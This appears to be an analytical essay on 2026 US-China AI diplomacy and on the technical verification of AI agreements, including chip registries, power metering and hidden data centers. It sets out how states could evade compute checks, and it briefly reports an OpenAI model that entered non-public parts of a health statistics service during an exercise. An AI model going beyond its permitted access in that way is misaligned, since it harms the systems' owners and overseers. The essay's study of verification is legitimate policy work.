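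The two governments discussed AI again in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their meetings in Beijing and Washington produced agreements that included better communication on AI risks. In early September, Reuters reported, in a story relayed by the Chinese-language site 华侨网, that the two sides were preparing the first formal talks on AI of Trump's second term, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side.

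Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline but mentions it only in the last sentence, after three paragraphs on trade. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

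Economic officials had therefore taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva. Bessent and He can make bargains because they also negotiate tariffs and farm sales. But either side can offer to cooperate on AI safety to win something else, so such an offer may reflect trade goals more than concern about AI. The change also makes it harder to know whom to ask. On October 8 a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, Wallstreetcn reports.

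### One agreement in two texts

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published its list of results late on the last night, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the full Chinese list.

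| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
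| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The texts match closely, which suggests that negotiators agreed on the wording. The match makes this the firmest AI commitment of 2026, much firmer than what Bessent later said Xi had accepted on military AI.

The difference in names probably has little practical effect, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But a channel for superintelligence incidents, taken literally, would cover no existing model, and an official could use that reading to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump did not define the term when he discussed the subject with Xi in November.

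The last row of the table is a small test of how reliable American summaries are. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but a day later the Chinese foreign ministry used the old one throughout. Xi may have been humoring his host, or may have thought the agreement covered only the American text. Either way, the American summary reported a polite response from Xi as an agreement, which is a reason to be careful with other American reports of what he accepted.

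The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on the day that report appeared that China wanted a global system of AI governance centered on the United Nations. He presented talks with the United States as one route to AI that benefits everyone. The two countries can still warn each other about accidents despite these conflicting aims.

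### The November round

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected to use the next round to discuss how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also planned to compare methods of testing models. China's summary of the agreement included none of these topics.

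As of November 17, neither government had announced a date for the talks due that month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange it had promised. Keeping such a loose commitment is weak evidence of good faith because the commitment is hard to break.

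Testing methods would be a sensible first thing to share. A government can explain how it checks a model for dangerous abilities without revealing how its best model scored. This avoids the problem, found in the race models, of rivals learning that they are close. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that isn't sensitive, and warns that distrust could slow even that.

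### What would trigger an alert?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That hotline was originally a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Their agreement reserved the line for "time of emergency" without listing which events qualified, but it specified the cable route, the equipment and a backup radio circuit. Operators at both ends tested the line around the clock. In 1971, the two countries agreed on a list of events that they would report to each other immediately, such as an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

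The AI channel could therefore be useful before anyone defines an incident, if someone is ready to answer it. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The September agreement partly addresses the risk of unanswered calls, since the two militaries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

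Definitions matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because a government may not know what a company's model has done. EconoTimes gives the example of an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, its defenders would have seen an intruder working from American computers. Stan reports that the United States has proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. American officials might have decided that an intrusion into a health statistics service did not qualify. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

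Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese hospital network, and Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. Suppose it also believes that Washington would send an alert after 80% of accidents, because it would not hear of the rest in time, and would falsely report an accident after 40% of deliberate attacks. An alert lowers Beijing's estimate to

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 18%

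but if no alert comes, the estimate rises to 56%. Before the channel existed, silence would have meant nothing. Once it exists, a company that is slow to tell its own government about an accident can make that government look guilty.

Washington could make an alert more convincing by including the details China would need to shut the intruder out, which a real attacker would not want to reveal. If only 10% of attackers would reveal them, such an alert would lower the estimate to 5%.

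### Chips: hostile acts or bargaining moves?

Both governments moved to restrict trade in AI while they were holding talks. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers, AsiaOne reports.

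| Reading | American chip restrictions | China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Keep computing power from Chinese hackers and armed forces | Prevent misuse, and keep Chinese methods from rivals |
| Hostile | Hold back China's whole economy | Make other countries depend on AI that Beijing can withhold |
| Bargaining | Gain something to trade away at a later summit | Gain something to trade for chips |

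Chip restrictions cost American companies sales, so they show that Washington will accept losses to keep China behind. But a government would accept those losses whether it feared Chinese hackers or wanted to dominate China. The new limit on rented computing is also hard to interpret because it closes a gap that the Chinese armed forces could have used but affects ordinary Chinese companies too. A narrower rule that let Chinese hospitals and shops rent chips after an identity check would have been better evidence of a defensive aim.

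The bargaining explanation fits the timing, but Washington does not seem to have offered in Shenzhen to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line", with the H200 still the best chip China could buy. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology. Domestic politics may explain the timing just as well, because the rules came after a scandal over alleged Chinese spying at Nvidia. The meeting planned for Miami in December and the end of the trade truce on January 10 will give Washington two more chances to make such an offer.

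Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that Chinese officials blame the restrictions on divisions within the administration and regard Trump as their best option, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). If she is right, they will give the restrictions little weight as evidence of what Trump wants. That could be a mistake, because Trump could have stopped the rules. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, run two of the departments that helped draft them.

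China's draft looks more like a bargaining move, because Beijing had learned from an earlier trade deal that it could get credit for withdrawing a rule it had only proposed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed among the deal's gains that China would effectively eliminate its "current and proposed" export controls on critical minerals. China's commerce ministry said of the AI draft that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one aim. But the draft already has some effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

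How China treats open models could eventually reveal more about its aims. The draft controls exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. As long as Beijing grants those licenses freely, the controls will do little to keep Chinese methods secret. If it began to refuse them for the strongest new models, that would suggest it had come to value a lead more than wide use of its models.

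China's chip purchases are another clue to its intentions. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. A country that thought the race would be decided in the next year or two would probably buy every good chip it could get, so the low orders suggest that Beijing expects a longer contest and cares more about self-sufficiency. They are better evidence of intent than China's reliance on small data centers, which could reflect a shortage, because declining to buy an available chip is a choice. However, Bessent was defending the restrictions when he made the claim, and the conditions on American licenses may have deterred some buyers.

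### Friendly words, unfriendly actions

Chip controls were one of several unfriendly actions that year. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American moves around the May summit, including sanctions on Chinese firms and a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. By November 16 the United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. According to China News Service, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether the agreement would affect the Shenzhen meeting. She said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI, but that the two sides were still in touch about the meeting.

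Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Such a rare gesture is a believable sign that Xi wanted the visit to go well, but it is poor evidence of what China plans to do with AI, because a leader who wanted to delay the next round of chip controls would have been just as welcoming. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) had concluded in May that Beijing was trying to forestall new controls and gain time. That fits Yoder's point that a state that expects to grow stronger has reason to behave well in the meantime, whatever its aims.

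The experiments on mobilization and withdrawal also found that observers tend to give more weight to a small hostile move than to a large friendly one. If Chinese officials do the same, the November restrictions may have canceled out much of the goodwill from September. Both governments could have reduced the damage by explaining in advance what their controls were for and what would end them.

### A company slows down

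Companies also send signals. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

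In Quek's scheme, the delay is mainly an installment cost. Anthropic loses time every week it waits and will not get it back, whatever it does in January. The announcement also ties the company's hands, because starting early would embarrass it if anyone found out. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, the Associated Press reported, so a false statement about its plans might also lead investors to sue.

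Anthropic may be giving up less than it appears to. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have begun training, and a company that was waiting for chips or fixing a software problem could describe the wait as caution. It can also use its computers for other research during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks.

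The gesture can be sincere despite its small effect, because a signal's credibility depends on what the sender gives up, not on how much it changes the world. Six weeks without progress on a flagship model could set back a company whose rivals are still training theirs. The gesture is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are worried, or at least that they value a reputation for caution. It also suggests they think they can spare the time, which a rival might take as a sign of strength.

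Beijing can infer little about Washington from Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Claude, because the government did not order the delay and had spent much of the year in a dispute with the company. If the administration required every American developer to wait, or pressed Anthropic to resume, that would be a signal from Washington.

Amodei argued publicly in January 2025 for strict controls on chip exports to China, and Beijing has been suspicious of American calls to slow down. Some Chinese observers may therefore see a pause by his company as an attempt to preserve a lead safely rather than as restraint. Amodei may sincerely want both a pause and export controls, but Chinese officials have little reason to assume he is sincere.

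### Progress or cheap talk?

Analysts disagreed about the year's diplomacy from the start. After the May summit, an assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had helped make the approach to the subject more pragmatic. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) argued that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. These judgments are compatible, because rivals can compete as hard as before and still work together to avoid accidents.

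The September agreement similarly divided opinion. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the visit as more pomp than substance. CBS News also found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency arrives. Ng quotes the consultant George Chen, who suggested that the two sides build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade.

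The skeptics are right that joining the dialogue reveals almost nothing about either country's aims. But its defenders mostly make the more modest claim that it could help prevent accidents, as vague pledges on military AI might. The agreement will be worth more than its critics expect if the two governments take three steps that would require little trust: naming the officials who will answer messages on the channel, sending a test message, and agreeing on two or three examples of a reportable incident.

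Starting with easy subjects such as farm sales, as Chen advises, may help officials get used to working together, but in Kydd's model of reassurance such small steps reveal little about intentions. A first exchange of incident reports would be a better test, because a state with something to hide would find it uncomfortable.

Other countries also want to set terms. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Almost any government could endorse human oversight and beneficial use without changing what it does. Independent checks would be harder to accept, both for insincere governments and for honest ones with secrets. Stan reports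 that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain may therefore have to choose between a compact that Washington will sign and one that includes independent checks.

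## Verification research: making AI commitments observable

The American and Chinese pledges on AI leave each government to take the other's word. Verification means checking, by technical means or inspection, that a state is keeping a commitment. If a rival would see a breach early enough to respond, it doesn't need to know whether the promise was sincere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that with good enough monitoring, it does not matter whether either side has aggressive aims, because neither would gain from cheating.

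Such checks show what a state is doing but not why. A hostile state that expects inspectors to catch any violation will comply just as a peaceful one does, so a clean inspection is weak evidence of what the state would do once the agreement ended. Its willingness to let inspectors in may be more informative, provided a state with something to hide would have refused.

### Inspections that reveal too much

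In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving aside the discount for later years, the first state keeps its word if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that the check exposes an attempt still under way. S is the reward the state would lose if its cheating ended the deal, G is what it would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.2, S is 5, G is 20 and k is 1, the state complies as long as τ is at least 50%. If G rises to 24, τ must be at least 70%.

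Closer inspection can always raise τ, so this condition alone would allow a deal however tempting it is to cheat. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as weak defenses. Suppose inspections that catch more than 60% of attempts to cheat would expose so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal. Any detection rate between 50% and 60% would then satisfy both sides when G is 20, but no rate would when G is 24. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main reason that arms control is rare.

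In their starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that misreading contributed to the 2003 war.

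Negotiators can sometimes design an inspection that reveals less sensitive information. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round, it proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Engineers working on AI verification are looking for similar ways to check compliance while limiting what an inspection reveals.

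### Where AI fits among dual-use technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two features of a technology to explain when the trade-off is severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see. Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies.

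| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| Military uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them. | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since the 1970s. Agreements almost never emerge. |

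Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone" and put AI in it. Any sign that an AI system has a military purpose would probably be in its code, and governments would fear that letting others see that code would reveal too much about the other forces and products that use AI. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect efforts to control military AI to fail.

That is probably too pessimistic for some promises. A technology can move from one cell to another, as missiles did when the superpowers began putting them in silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads. A promise also doesn't have to mention military purposes. A limit on the size of training runs applies equally to a hospital's model and an army's, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. But they would still be working in buildings full of commercial and military secrets.

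### Checking a promise to give notice

Suppose the United States and China each promise to give 30 days' notice before any training run above 10²⁶ operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of checking such a promise into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what its owner claims, that it complies with the rule, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no large secret data centers. A cheater will look for the weakest check, so three excellent checks are of little use if the fourth is poor.

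The table sets out the main checks. The judgments of readiness draw mostly on Baker and colleagues and on *Verification for International AI Governance*.

| Check | What it could detect | How a state might evade it | Readiness and lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with spot checks from factory to disposal | Chips missing from declared sites | Hold back chips bought before the registry began, or divert new ones in transit | Needs little new technology. Could start soon for new chips, but older ones take longer to trace. |
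| Power meters and other sensors in data centers | More computing than the declared work needs | Keep the extra work within the margin of error | Prototypes exist. Devices might take several months, and proof that they resist cheating longer. |
| Workload records, with network taps and re-runs of samples | False descriptions of a job | Fake the records, or disguise training as ordinary service to users | Mostly designs. Similar lead time, plus secure computers that both sides trust. |
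| On-chip mechanisms | Which code and data a chip used | Exploit flaws in the chip's security | Some features are on sale. New ones would take several years to spread. |
| Inspectors | Extra chips, broken seals, disconnected sensors | Delay access, or move equipment first | Decades of nuclear practice. Could begin once governments agreed on access. |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Rely on a few loyal people | Quick to set up, but of uncertain effect. |

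A registry of AI chips is feasible because few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

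Inspectors can check workload records without repeating a whole training run. If an owner faked 5% of the pieces of a run, re-running 50 randomly chosen pieces would expose at least one fake 92% of the time. But an owner might invent records that pass the test, and re-running declared jobs can't reveal a job the owner left out.

Power meters could reveal the undeclared job, because the chips would use more electricity than the declared work required. How well this works depends on the margin of error and the number of chips. If the accounts are accurate to within 5%, a site with 30,000 H100s could hide the work of 1,500 chips, which would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A country with a million H100s could hide the work of 50,000, which would reach the same total in about two months if engineers could train one model across many sites.

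Researchers have begun to test such sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 draws during training, service to users and non-AI work, including runs that hid training inside declared service. This is the right kind of evasion to test, but measurements from one chip are much weaker evidence than a trial in a data center whose owner is trying to cheat. Work on network traffic is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for inspectors to check later.

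On-chip mechanisms would give the clearest view, since each chip would sign a record of the code and data it used. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used some existing security features to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. China would also have to trust security features from American designers. Engineers often cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

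Inspectors and whistleblowers need far less preparation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods offers for AI. One nuclear practice that would carry over easily is having the host escort inspectors wherever they go, which limits what they can learn.

Brundage proposes a worldwide system of rewards for people who expose false claims about AI, modeled on the bounties American securities regulators pay for reports of fraud. Its value would depend on how many people knew the truth. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 64% when 50 people know and 18% when only ten do. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government would choose the most loyal people and threaten the rest. The Soviet biological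 weapons program expanded for nearly 18 years, across dozens of facilities, before a laboratory director defected.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

A state can show how it trained a particular model by producing the records, but to show that it has trained no other large model, it has to account for every large group of chips it might have used. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail, because the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The times below assume that chips run at 40% of their top speed. The last column uses the strictest of the proposed bans Koopmanschap and Barten compared, whose thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

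| Hidden H100s | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 9 to 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-meter container | 79 years | 9 to 10 months |

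Satellite detection is therefore just about good enough for a limit of 10²⁶, but not for one of 10²⁴. The evidence on satellites is thin, however, because it comes from one automated classifier, which recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the classifier was not tested against owners trying to hide their data centers, and Koopmanschap and Barten think such owners could hide even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

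A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something had there been anything to find. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival has a secret site at 10%. If its search would find a large site 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 2%. If it would find a small site only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to 9%.

Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors with enough access could have proved that Iraq had no weapons program, which some scholars have called impossible. They note that an American-led survey team did prove it after the invasion, but by then there was no regime left for the inspections to endanger. The argument suggests that a state can prove a negative if it exposes nearly everything, a requirement that deters most states.

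Tracking new chips makes verification easier over time, because a secret stock that can't grow will slowly fall behind. It does not help with secret models. A state could have trained one before the agreement or stolen one, and a copy takes up very little storage space. Inspectors might notice if the state ran the model on thousands of chips, but probably not if it used only a few. Foreclosure guarantees, which would remove dangerous options from AI systems, have the same weakness, because a rival would have to believe that no unrestricted copy existed.

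### Limits on use, and limits that wear out

Rules about hardware are easier to check than rules about use. A chip stays where its owner puts it, but the owner can switch it from serving customers to planning an attack within minutes. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, its rating improves only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. Weapons move around, armies guard their secrets, and a narrow military task may need only a small model, which a count of large training runs would miss.

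For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behavior and watch for its effects. For example, two governments could promise not to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems. Each would look for intrusions into its own networks, and neither would have to open its laboratories. But the victim would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

Training limits also become less effective as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years 10,000 hidden H100s could do in five weeks what takes them more than nine months now. Governments could lower the limit, but each reduction would make violations possible at smaller, less visible sites. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude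 models it released in 2026, so a promise to give notice of training runs above that size would already have failed to cover them.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful than Koopmanschap and Barten, even though it assumes that efficiency will improve rapidly and that training will be spread over many sites. This is mostly because its proposals focus on data centers that inspectors know about, and it relies largely on intelligence gathered without consent to find the rest.

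### Whether verification would come in time, and whom it would favor

Brundage argues that research on credible signals of benign AI is urgent because developers who can't tell whether their rivals are being careful will cut corners to keep up. Brundage counts a developer as benign if it convinces outsiders that it will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. Outsiders should also be confident that it is not planning deliberate harm, and that they would see signs well in advance if it began to. That last requirement concerns motives, but it calls for early warning of a change in plans rather than proof that plans will never change, and verification can help provide that warning.

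Brundage also recommends high-profile trials modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. The AI trials could begin with companies' systems, and armed forces might eventually test each other's. Brundage concedes that armed forces able to prove they were harmless might choose not to, either to deter an enemy or to keep their options open.

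Verification equipment may come too late. Five years of serious effort from December 2026 would end in December 2031, and governments have not yet begun an effort on that scale. If AI produced a large shift in power before then, a frightened rival would have to decide, without reliable checks, whether to attack. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programs and interviews could provide some assurance early on, while engineers test the devices. They also point out that shocks such as the Cuban missile crisis have led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. That is a reason to develop the equipment beforehand, since political will can form in a crisis much faster than engineers can build trustworthy sensors.

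Verification may also favor whoever is ahead. A verified cap on training would let the leader keep its best models while stopping its rival from training larger ones to catch up. China has already complained that American calls to slow AI are meant to hold China back, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that it seems unwilling to consider arms control until it reaches parity with the United States. A duty to give notice is easier to accept, because it forbids nothing and applies most often to whoever trains the largest models. But notices would show each side how close the race was, and in some of the race models described earlier, that knowledge leads competitors to take more risks.

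Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification would let both countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other. Amodo has a commercial interest in the argument because it supplied the equipment for the H200 measurements. The argument is sound on cheating, but Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on a pace that China did not see as a way to keep it behind.
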